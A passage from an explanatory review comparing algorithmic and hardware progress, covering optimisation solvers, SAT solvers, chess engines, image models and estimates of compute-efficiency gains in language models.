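Projecting the catalogue's rates forward would also be risky. Algorithms for a problem tend to improve in large jumps separated by long gaps, as matrix multiplication did, and a yearly average makes one or two jumps look like a steady trend. From 1940 to 2019, a family with an n² algorithm had only a 0.5% chance per year of moving to a method that takes about n steps. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work that found asymptotically optimal algorithms for around half of the problems, so any further gains there have to come from smaller constants, approximation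 or better hardware.

### Grace's six domains

For *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Grace (2013) looked mostly at working programs and their results. She concluded that algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware in many of the areas she studied. If hardware doubles performance every two years, algorithms alone would double it every two to four years.

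| Domain | Progress | Part due to hardware | Main weakness of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | About 10% less time a year | Little: similar machines throughout | Only three competitions, 2007–2011 |
| Chess and Go | About 50 rating points a year in chess, one handicap stone a year in Go | About half | Rough estimates of what faster machines add |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear | Later records used far more computation |
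| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half | Examples from a report arguing for such projects |
| Operations research | Some solvers doubled in speed each year | None: same modern machines | Singled out after fast progress |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in accuracy | Not separated | Accuracy doesn't convert into speed |

Boolean satisfiability means finding true-or-false values that meet a set of logical conditions. The operations research solvers choose the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. In both cases the programs ran on the same or similar machines, so Grace could infer the algorithmic gain almost directly from the running times.

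For games, Grace had to subtract hardware's contribution from the total improvement. A Go program of middling strength beats a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65% of the time, a difference of roughly 100 rating points. Grace multiplied the points per doubling by the number of hardware doublings to estimate hardware's contribution, and attributed the rest to algorithms. However, the points per doubling shrink as programs get stronger, and many of the Go programs ran on unknown machines. Hernandez and Brown note that most of these estimates require a good deal of judgement.

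The two domains with the most direct measurements both fall outside Grace's headline range of 50% to 100% of hardware progress. Solvers that double in speed every year improve twice as fast as hardware that doubles every two years. Satisfiability programs take about 10% less time each year, which doubles their speed in about 6.6 years, so they improve less than a third as fast as the hardware. The range fits the games and the physics simulations, where Grace had to rely on rough subtraction or on other people's charts. It is a fair summary of several noisy estimates, but not an average to apply to a new field.

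Grace advises readers to treat many of the figures as optimistic, because people notice and report the problems that improve fastest. This effect can be large, as the satisfiability data show. One researcher collected examples to illustrate fast progress, including a problem that took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, on hardware that Grace could not identify. Overall improvement was far smaller in the competitions, where organizers reused problems without knowing how much faster programs would become at solving them.

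Unlike Sherry and Thompson, Grace found mostly smooth progress on a scale of several years. Both findings can be right, because a working program gets faster through many small changes, few of which alter its asymptotic complexity. A catalogue of complexity formulas misses most of these changes but records the rare new method, whether or not anyone uses it.

The report's evidence on machine learning is the most out of date. AI Impacts warned in 2017 that its summary of the report left out everything since 2013 and that machine learning had progressed faster in the meantime. Even when the report was written, the contributions of algorithms and hardware were hard to separate. Grace quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who attributed AlexNet's 2012 victory to a well-established type of network, a few tricks and a "ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs". For older kinds of software, Grace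 recommends that future work separate the two more directly by finding the historical programs and running them on modern machines.

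## Running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones

The experiment that Grace recommended needs an old and a new program for the same job, and an old and a new computer. Running each program on each computer gives four times to compare, as in this invented example:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1,000 hours | 50 hours |
| New program | 100 hours | 2 hours |

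The new computer runs the old program 20 times as fast. On the old computer, the new program is 10 times as fast as the old one. If these gains multiplied, the new program would take 5 hours on the new computer. It takes 2 hours, so using both together gives a further speedup of 2.5 times. This might come from a method that needs more memory than the old computer has.

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment like this on chess programs. His post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed measuring how little compute a new program needs to beat an old one running on hardware from the old program's time, and how much compute the old program needs to beat the new one running on modern hardware. Only the second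 measurement includes the benefit of adaptation. The distinction matters for forecasting what more software research could achieve, because adaptation also depends on bigger computers.

Few studies fill in all four cells. Old programs often won't start on new systems, and new ones may not run on old chips.

### Linear and integer programming

A linear program is the problem of making a total as large or as small as possible within a list of limits, when the total and the limits are all simple weighted sums. For example, a bakery with limited flour and oven time faces one when it works out how many loaves and cakes to bake for the most profit. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) reports that the first linear program ever solved, in 1947, had 77 variables and 9 constraints and took 120 person-days. Robert Bixby co-founded the companies behind CPLEX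 and Gurobi, two of the leading commercial solvers.

The allowed plans form a solid with flat faces, and if a best plan exists, at least one corner is a best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges. Interior-point methods, practical since 1984, move through the inside of the solid instead.

In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send out. A solver first ignores that rule. If the answer calls for 3.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most 3 trucks and another with at least 4, and repeats this until it can prove that it has the best plan. The tree of cases can grow exponentially, so removing branches early can save an enormous amount of work. One way to do this is to add a cutting plane, a constraint that excludes some fractional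 answers without excluding any whole-number ones.

### The 43-million-fold speed-up

*Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US President's science advisers (PCAST), gives the best-known figures on solvers, which come from the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Over the 15 years, that is an average factor of 1.58 a year for processors and 2.04 for algorithms.

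Nobody timed an 82-year run, but the figure for algorithms matches a real test in Bixby's slides. The model had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, and he ran three versions of CPLEX on the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4:

| Version | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| CPLEX 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| CPLEX 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives almost exactly 82 years, so the 82-year figure looks like an extrapolation from the new machine to an old one. The test therefore covers only the new-computer column of the crossed design, and the factor of 1,000 for hardware is a round estimate. A typical computer of 1988 probably didn't have enough memory to hold the model.

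The gain for algorithms is real, but far from typical. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, review earlier studies that ran successive versions of CPLEX on hundreds or thousands of models. The averages are geometric means, which keep a few huge gains from dominating:

| Problems and period | Average speed-up | Speed-up on large or hard models |
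|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1997–2001 | 2.3 | over 20 (more than 500,000 rows) |
| Mixed-integer, 1997–2002 | about 12 | 528 (old version took over 27 hours) |
| Mixed-integer, 2002–2012 | 4.7 | up to 79 (hard for the old version) |

Grötschel's model is large, and better methods save more on large problems, as they did in the catalogue of algorithms. The 2003 version solved it about 90 times as fast as the 1997 version, while the average speed-up for linear models between 1997 and 2001 was only 2.3-fold. The period was also unusually good for linear programming algorithms. Interior-point methods matured in the 1990s and the simplex method unexpectedly kept up with them, but Bixby said in 2017 that there had been little progress since 2004. Some of the gap between the two columns of speed-ups comes from selection, though. A model can be slow in one version because that version handles it badly,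 so choosing models that were slow in the old version favours the new one.

### Counting problems that the old solver never finished

For integer programming, Bixby reports a 29,530-fold speed-up from CPLEX 1.2 in 1991 to CPLEX 11.0 in 2007. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that found an average speed-up of 67.9-fold between the same two versions. Bixby's figure is equivalent to a 1.9-fold speed-up each year, and Lodi's to 1.3-fold.

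The main reason is probably the time limit. Testers stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, by which time the 1991 version had solved 15% of the models and the 2007 version 67%. Suppose the old version would have needed 30 million seconds for a model that the new one solves in 30. The true speedup is a millionfold, but a direct comparison that stops at the limit records only a thousandfold. Bixby instead multiplied the speedups from each version to the next. The time limit lowers this estimate less, because consecutive versions can finish more of the same models. But if the speedups at different steps come from different models, their product may not describe the improvement on any one model.

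Hernandez and Brown point out that Bixby, as head of Gurobi, had an incentive to show large gains. They also note that time limits make early solvers look better than they were, which understates the gains.

Bixby estimates that software for integer programming became 1.3 million times as fast between 1991 and about 2017. By his figures, the newer software on a 1991 machine would solve an integer program about 300 times as fast as the 1991 software on a newer machine, which implies that hardware improved by a factor of about 4,300. If Lodi's 67.9 replaces 29,530 for the years up to 2007, however, the total gain from software falls to about 2,900, and the old software on the newer machine would be somewhat faster. Lodi's figure is too low because of the time limit, so software probably did contribute more than hardware, but the factor of 300 is uncertain.

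Some of the progress came from old mathematics. Ralph Gomory published his cutting planes in the 1950s, but commercial solvers made little use of such ideas until 1998, when CPLEX, as Bixby puts it, "mined" the theoretical backlog. Dating progress by publication would place that gain 40 years too early.

### Solvers of 2001 and 2020

Koch and colleagues compared two generations of solvers, using the fastest result from each generation on each problem. The older generation consisted of CPLEX, Xpress and, for linear programs, MOSEK, in versions from 2000 to 2003. The newer generation consisted of those programs and two newer competitors, in versions from 2017 to 2020. On average, the newer solvers were about 9 times as fast on linear programs and about 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs.

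To measure hardware progress, Koch and colleagues ran the same old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and an Intel i7-9700. The newer chip was 21 times as fast on average across 33 linear programs, with speedups ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times. They also tested a part of CPLEX that had apparently not changed in 20 years, and its average time on 16 problems fell from 1,146 seconds to 56. Keeping the newer chip's other cores busy halved that speedup.

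Hardware contributed a speedup of about 20, more than algorithms did for linear programming but less than they did for integer programming. The yearly factors are about 1.16 for hardware, 1.12 for linear solvers and 1.22 for mixed-integer solvers. The hardware factor is far below the growth in computing per dollar, which is roughly 1.5 times a year, partly because it leaves out price and the extra cores. The new solvers could use up to eight cores, while most of the old code could use only one, so the factor of 50 for mixed-integer solvers includes some benefit from hardware that the old programs couldn't use.

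The experiment can't measure that benefit because the new solvers don't run on 32-bit computers from 2001, so there are no results for new programs on old machines. Graphics chips will make it even harder to separate algorithmic progress from hardware progress. No leading solver used them in 2020, but *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists GPU acceleration among the field's recent advances.

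The averages also leave out what may be the largest improvement. Of the 240 integer programs in the main test set, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within 24 hours, and the new solvers finish many of those within minutes. Koch and colleagues excluded these problems from the average because they could have produced any speed-up they liked by adding more such problems and extending the time limit. They say a hard integer program almost always goes from unsolvable to solvable because of a better algorithm. Algorithms and hardware then both make it faster to solve until it becomes easy, after which most further gains come from hardware.

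Another bias favours the new solvers. The integer programs came from MIPLIB, a public library on which developers compete and to which they have tuned their products, so the factor of 50 may overstate the gain for customers with other kinds of problems. Even on MIPLIB, five problems from the 2003 edition were still unsolved when the study appeared.

### Satisfiability

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested all four combinations of old and new programs and computers on real machines. They gathered old computers from friends and colleagues, chose a 1999 Pentium III running at 467 MHz, and compared it with an Intel Xeon server bought in 2019. The test set had 200 satisfiability problems, the kind of true-or-false puzzle that Grace also covered. Every solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per problem.

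| Solver | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Any of the old three | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Any of the new three | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old machine solved 94 problems on average, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new machine. Both groups solved 124 problems when counting every problem that at least one solver in the group could finish. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

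The two kinds of progress also reinforce each other. On the new machine, the old solvers solved 27 more problems on average, while the new ones solved 97 more. Grasp solved only three more, probably because the problems it couldn't solve would have taken it far longer than 900 seconds. MapleSat19 won a major solver competition in 2019, yet it was the weakest of the new solvers on the old machine. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern chips, which would be adaptation in Christiano's sense.

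*Algorithmic progress in language models* cites the tie as a sign that algorithms have been just as impactful as hardware. That is fair for this test, but the test counted solved problems rather than measuring speed, and a different set of problems could break the tie. Fichte and colleagues rejected many recent competition problems as too large for the old machine, which helped the old solvers by removing some of the hardest cases. But developers have widely used the chosen problems for tuning, which helps the new solvers.

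### Chess engines

Chess programs have Elo ratings, like human players. A player rated 400 Elo above an opponent should score about ten times as many points in games between them.

The finding that modern Stockfish on a 1994 PC would match Deep Blue's playing strength came from a simulation. *Measuring hardware overhang* limited how many positions Stockfish 8, from 2016, could examine, and used old speed tests to work out which computer could examine that many in tournament time. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level, about 2,850 rating points, at 68 million instructions per second, and the 1994 chip could run 70 million. The test didn't reduce Stockfish's memory to that of a 1994 PC, so the real machine might have played somewhat worse.

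*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021), by the same poster as that simulation, reports the opposite test. Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, played Stockfish 13 on modern servers. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which implies a rating 941 ± 63 points below Stockfish's. Stockfish's rating on that hardware is 3,630, which puts Rebel's at 2,689. Rebel's rating on a 90 MHz Pentium was 2,415, so about 200 times as much computing power added only 274 points. By that reckoning, hardware explains 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the old machine and Stockfish on the new one, and software explains the other 77%.

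Over a shorter period the split is more even. Between 2013 and 2021, good desktop chips became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. Giving the 2013 version of Stockfish eight times as much computing power closed 189 points of the 379-point gap between it and the 2021 version.

These percentages depend on the length of the gap, because each doubling of compute adds fewer points than the one before. Ratios of compute are easier to interpret. The 2013 Stockfish needs about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, so software improved by a factor of 1.54 a year, compared with 1.30 for chips. Rebel needs about 800 times as many positions per move to match Stockfish 13. *Measuring hardware overhang* finds that the advantage of modern software shrinks on very slow machines such as 1980s PCs, so at least some of the software progress is adaptation to faster hardware.

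Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network, whose training took computing power that Rebel's programmers didn't have. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge gained through such training, or at least measure its effect, because otherwise the experiment would treat gains from large computers as gains from better programming.

### Does software waste faster hardware?

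This seems to contradict Wirth's law that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up. The writer and computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar complaint in 2000. He doubted that faster chips would soon lead to human-like machines, because large programs still broke easily and software was becoming more bloated as processors improved.

Wirth and Lanier were thinking of everyday software, whose makers compete largely on features and convenience, whereas solver companies compete on published speed tests. On the same chip, the unchanged part of CPLEX took 55.6 seconds on average in the 2000 version and 55.8 in the 2019 version, so the development around it had not slowed it down. Wirth may well be right about word processors and websites, which none of these experiments tested.

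Leiserson and his co-authors show how much faster an inefficient program can be made to run on the same computer. They multiplied two matrices with 4,096 rows each using a short Python program, which took about seven hours. Rewriting it in C, a language closer to the machine, made it 47 times as fast. They then divided the work among 18 processor cores, kept the data being processed in fast memory near the cores, and used instructions that handle several numbers at once. The final version took 0.4 seconds, more than 60,000 times as fast as the original.

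Every version of the program does the same 137 billion additions and multiplications, so algorithmic efficiency, measured in FLOP, did not change. Strassen's method would cut the number of multiplications by a factor of about five at most for matrices of this size. Tuning can therefore give a far larger speed-up than a famous algorithmic discovery, but only once, and only to a program that started out very slow. Engineers who regularly multiply matrices have had well-tuned libraries for decades. Much of the gain would also disappear on an old chip with one core and no instructions for operating on several numbers at once.

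Companies don't disclose everything they change in their commercial solvers, which makes it harder to separate tuning from new methods. The satisfiability experiment offers a cleaner comparison because Fichte and colleagues also ran programs that Donald Knuth had written in one plain style, without special tricks for the hardware. On the 2019 machine, Knuth's version of a search method from the early 1960s solved 4 of the 200 problems. His version of the method that replaced it in the late 1990s, which learns a new condition from each dead end to avoid repeating the mistake, solved 98. When another of his programs simplified each problem first, the counts rose to 45 and 104.

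## Reaching the same AI score with less training compute

For AI models, the closest equivalent to the solver experiments is to fix a benchmark score and compare how much training compute different models need to reach it. To estimate the rate of progress, researchers take each model that reached the score with less compute than any before it, and plot its training compute against its release date. If the compute needed falls by the same factor each year, the points form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope gives that factor.

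### AlexNet's score, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's own score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For 79.1% of the test images, the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. They trained AlexNet and a series of later networks from public code, and counted the compute each needed to match that score. The compute is the number of operations per image times the number of images times the number of passes through the collection, so the gain has two parts:

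| Network | Year | Gain from fewer passes | Gain from fewer operations per image | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet did more than twice as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, but it needed only 8 passes through the training data to reach AlexNet's score, compared with 90 for AlexNet. EfficientNet needed 4 passes and did half as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet. VGG-11 was more accurate than AlexNet by the end of its training, but it used more compute to reach AlexNet's score, so it did not set a record for training efficiency.

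The required compute fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months, or a factor of 1.68 a year. At the rate of Moore's law, hardware would have improved 11-fold over the same period. That gain is in addition to the 44-fold reduction, which counts operations. A faster chip makes each operation cheaper but doesn't change how many a method needs, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to divide 44 by 11 and credit algorithms with only a factor of 4. Suppose that training AlexNet cost $1,000 on 2012 hardware. EfficientNet would have cost about $23 on the same hardware, and AlexNet about $91 on hardware 11 times as good. EfficientNet on the better hardware would have cost about $2, because the two gains multiply to 484.

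Dollar costs can fall even faster. Hernandez and Brown cite the DAWNBench competition, whose entrants took less than a year to cut the cost of reaching the score of ResNet-50, a stronger network, from $2,323 to $12.60. They preferred to count operations because that 184-fold drop also includes cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips.

The 44 is approximate. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks' learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) fell during training. This often cut the compute the networks needed to reach AlexNet's score by a factor of two to four, but barely affected their final accuracy. Further tuning could raise the 44, since the newer networks' designers were not trying to pass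 AlexNet's score quickly.

The compute needed fell faster on other tasks, measured over shorter periods. In English-to-French translation, the 2017 Transformer model matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a halving every six months. The compute needed to reach a given level of play fell 8-fold in about a year in Go and 5-fold in two months in the video game Dota 2. But each game result came from a single research group, and part of the original Dota 2 compute was due to changes to the game during training.

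### Fitting a line to two models

With only two models, the slope of the line is simple to calculate:

yearly factor = (compute of older model ÷ compute of newer model)^(12/m)

where m is the number of months between them. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post, Scher compares two language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, counting only the parameters that the model uses on that token. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after adding 10% for later stages of training. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months later, used about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and scored higher. The compute fell by a factor of 11, so the yearly factor is:

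11^(12/7.5) = 11^1.6 ≈ 46

The exponent magnifies errors. If the compute ratio is wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be 15 or 140. If the newer model had come out one month later, the answer would be 30. A factor-of-two error matters much less over AlexNet's seven years, where it would change the yearly rate from about 1.7 to 1.6 or 1.9.

The method fails when the models were released very close together. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. From this, the formula gives an implausible yearly factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. The two companies had trained their models in parallel, so the gap reflects differences between developers at one date and is almost no evidence of change over time.

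### Estimates for language models

Scher's main analysis fits lines to more models, combining Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index from Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. He took score thresholds five points apart and fitted a line to the record-setting models at each one, using releases from 2023 to 2025. Some of the results were:

| Index score reached | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
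|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |

The median across all the thresholds is 16× a year. The average, using weights Scher chose himself, is 57×, which is the source of the "60×" in his title. Removing the 45-point threshold lowers the average to about 25× but barely changes the median. Scher's overall guess is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

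Epoch AI gets a lower figure by comparing models five years apart. Its newsletter reports that gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI released in 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. To convert the higher score into a compute saving, Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's models without reasoning training. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, or about 30 to 3,000 over the five years. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters on every token, while gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card. The newer model could therefore train on nearly 50 times as much text with the same compute.

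Reasoning models learn, largely by trial and error, to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates the gain from this single change in method. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. On a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times the compute it actually used. Across three benchmarks in science and mathematics, the gain was on the order of 10×. Reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute.

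That 10× is a one-off gain, so its yearly rate depends on how often such gains occur. One every year would contribute a factor of 10 a year, while one every three years would contribute only about 2.2. The gain also varies by task, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken. The true gain may be larger than 10×, because the curve attributes all of the later GPT models' improvement to compute, although they also had better methods. The gpt-oss comparison probably has the same bias.

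### Smaller models and the densing law

The "densing law" measures progress in parameters instead of training compute. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number the model actually has. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), a fit to 29 open models found that density doubles about every 3.3 months, or 12-fold a year.

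This can't be compared directly with the fastest estimates for training compute, though it looks close to them. A developer who halves a model's parameters and doubles its training text uses the same compute as before. If the smaller model performs as well, its density has doubled but training compute hasn't fallen. Developers of models for phones and laptops have good reason to make this trade, because a smaller model takes less compute to run.

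The law also seems to fail for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models on factual questions. If the law held for facts, accuracy at a given model size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured rise was about a tenth of that and indistinguishable from zero. Small models have become much better at reasoning but don't appear to store more facts per parameter, so newer, smaller models can match older, larger ones on only some capabilities.

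### How much the lines can bear

Each line for language models is fitted to very few data points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies much the same method as Scher to a different measure of capability and finds yearly reductions in training compute of 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. The rate goes from 3× to 400× and back to 10× as the required capability rises slightly. The paper calls the method "quite unreliable" and prefers a regression. Scher replies that the regression is just as short of data, since a crucial step uses only 12 models from three families.

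In the discussion under Scher's post, a critic replied that the wide spread is the problem, because choices that shouldn't matter much change the result enormously. The critic also suspected that the results depended heavily on two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic then withdrew the objection about those two models. The median is the better figure to use, since one odd model or threshold can't move it far.

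The compute figures are often guesses, because many developers publish neither the size of their models nor the amount of training text. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because of errors in a couple of models' compute estimates. Selecting the model with the lowest compute estimate at every step makes such errors worse, because a model whose compute is underestimated can be wrongly selected, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out of the analysis unless it is the first model on the line. Scher therefore left out the least certain estimates. When he included them, the yearly factor at one threshold exceeded 10¹⁶.

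Missing models can distort the start of a line too. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index and is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, because weaker models from before 2023 lack either a score or a compute estimate. The lines for the lowest scores therefore start from a model trained with far more compute than those scores required, which exaggerates the later fall in compute.

Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, so that a newer model matches an older one's score without being as good at other work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked for this by comparing models' performance on benchmarks for which leading developers had reported results with their performance on other benchmarks. Models seemed slightly more capable on the first group, by two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is somewhat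 reassuring about selective tuning, but it doesn't show whether benchmarks in general resemble real work. Scher's index has a related bias because it includes recent tests of skills, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models for in 2023.

The choice of score affects the estimate even when the data are good. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* raises this objection to the AlexNet result. If the target is easy, old methods can reach it with a little extra compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. Old methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, which makes algorithms seem to explain everything. Hernandez and Brown were surprised to find nearly the same halving time, 17 months, for ResNet-50's higher score. That check is weaker than it sounds, because they report a 10-fold gain for ResNet-50 while the compute figures in OpenAI's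 summary table imply nearly 23-fold. The starting model also matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that when gains depend on scale, progress can look rapid relative to one older model and absent relative to another.

Reasoning models raise a problem that AlexNet didn't, because they reduce training compute partly by doing more work each time they answer. By Scher's estimate, running the whole index cost about $3.40 with the older Qwen model and about $38 with the newer one, which wrote around seven times as much text. The newer model needed 11 times less compute to train, but running the tests on it cost about 11 times as much. Scher thinks the running cost matters little for judging whether a model can do something dangerous at all, since the compute for even a successful cyberattack costs little. For a company that answers millions of ordinary questions a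 day, the running cost could easily outweigh the saving on training.

Still, most of the evidence suggests that the compute needed to reach a given score falls at least severalfold each year. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10× a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4× from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Even 2× a year is faster than the improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar, which has been 1.35× to 1.5× a year. Software may also have outpaced the compute used in the largest training runs, which has grown fivefold a year, but that depends on which of these estimates is right and on whether matching an old result is a fair test of progress.

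### Catching up and getting there first

Every line in this section starts when a model first reaches a score, then shows how much training compute later models need to match it. Scher calls this catch-up progress. It differs from frontier progress, which is how much more capable the best models become through better methods, for a given amount of compute.

Catching up is easier than getting there first. Later developers know the goal is reachable and may know how it was reached. They can also train a small model on the outputs of the first developer's larger one (distillation), and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose the largest run used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation might let a developer match that model with 10²³ FLOP, but it doesn't follow that using another 10²⁵ would produce a model 100 times further ahead in effective compute. Multiplying a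 yearly catch-up rate of 16× by fivefold yearly growth in compute would give an 80-fold yearly rise in effective compute, but most of that rise could come from imitation.

Distilled models are hard to exclude because developers often don't disclose how they trained a model. Scher also thinks excluding them would be wrong when the question is how fast others catch up, because developers will keep using existing models to build new ones.

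Frontier progress could be faster than catch-up in one respect. If extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns for the most capable models, a better method may save more compute for those models than on an old benchmark. A trend line fitted to the old benchmark would miss that extra saving. Like the AlexNet figure, it would also leave out the advance that first reached the score.

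## Statistical estimates from hundreds of published AI models

Researchers can estimate progress by fitting one equation to every model they can find, with separate terms for a model's size and its date. This uses far more of the evidence than drawing a line through record-setting models, which relies on only a handful of models and depends on the chosen score. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes the method as averaging over many score thresholds to get a single growth rate. The method needs a lot of good data and assumes a particular scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

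### A scaling law with a calendar

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues start from a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates that depend on the exponents α and β. A and B are constants.

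This law describes a single method. To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues multiply N and D by efficiency terms that grow with the publication year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

If b is 0.69, each training token has the same effect as two did a year earlier. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two efficiencies' growth rates. If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

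A computer then finds the constants that best fit the losses of real models. Roughly, comparing models of different sizes from the same year shows the effect of scale, and comparing models of similar size from different years shows the effect of newer methods.

### The eight-month estimate

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models that researchers had tested on three standard text collections, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models, from 2012 to 2023, had all the information the equation needs. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more. The team tried around 90 versions of the equation and tested them by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss.

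In the preferred version of the equation, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is usually summarized as eight months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.83 a year. The interval corresponds to factors of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6. Pooling the ten best versions of the equation gives a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

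By this estimate, algorithms improved much faster than chip performance per dollar but more slowly than the total compute used for training, which was doubling about every six months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also includes gains from better training data, because the equation can't separate those from gains made by using the same data better.

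The paper is also the source of a widely quoted figure, a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023. This figure is an extrapolation based on a doubling every eight months for 9.6 years, or 14.4 doublings. Using the ends of the 95% interval for the doubling time, the gain over the same period could be from about 250-fold to 40-million-fold. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, but such a pair would be unlikely because few early researchers trained language models with enormous amounts of compute.

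### Dividing the credit

Physical compute grew about a millionfold over those years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth and algorithms for 42%.

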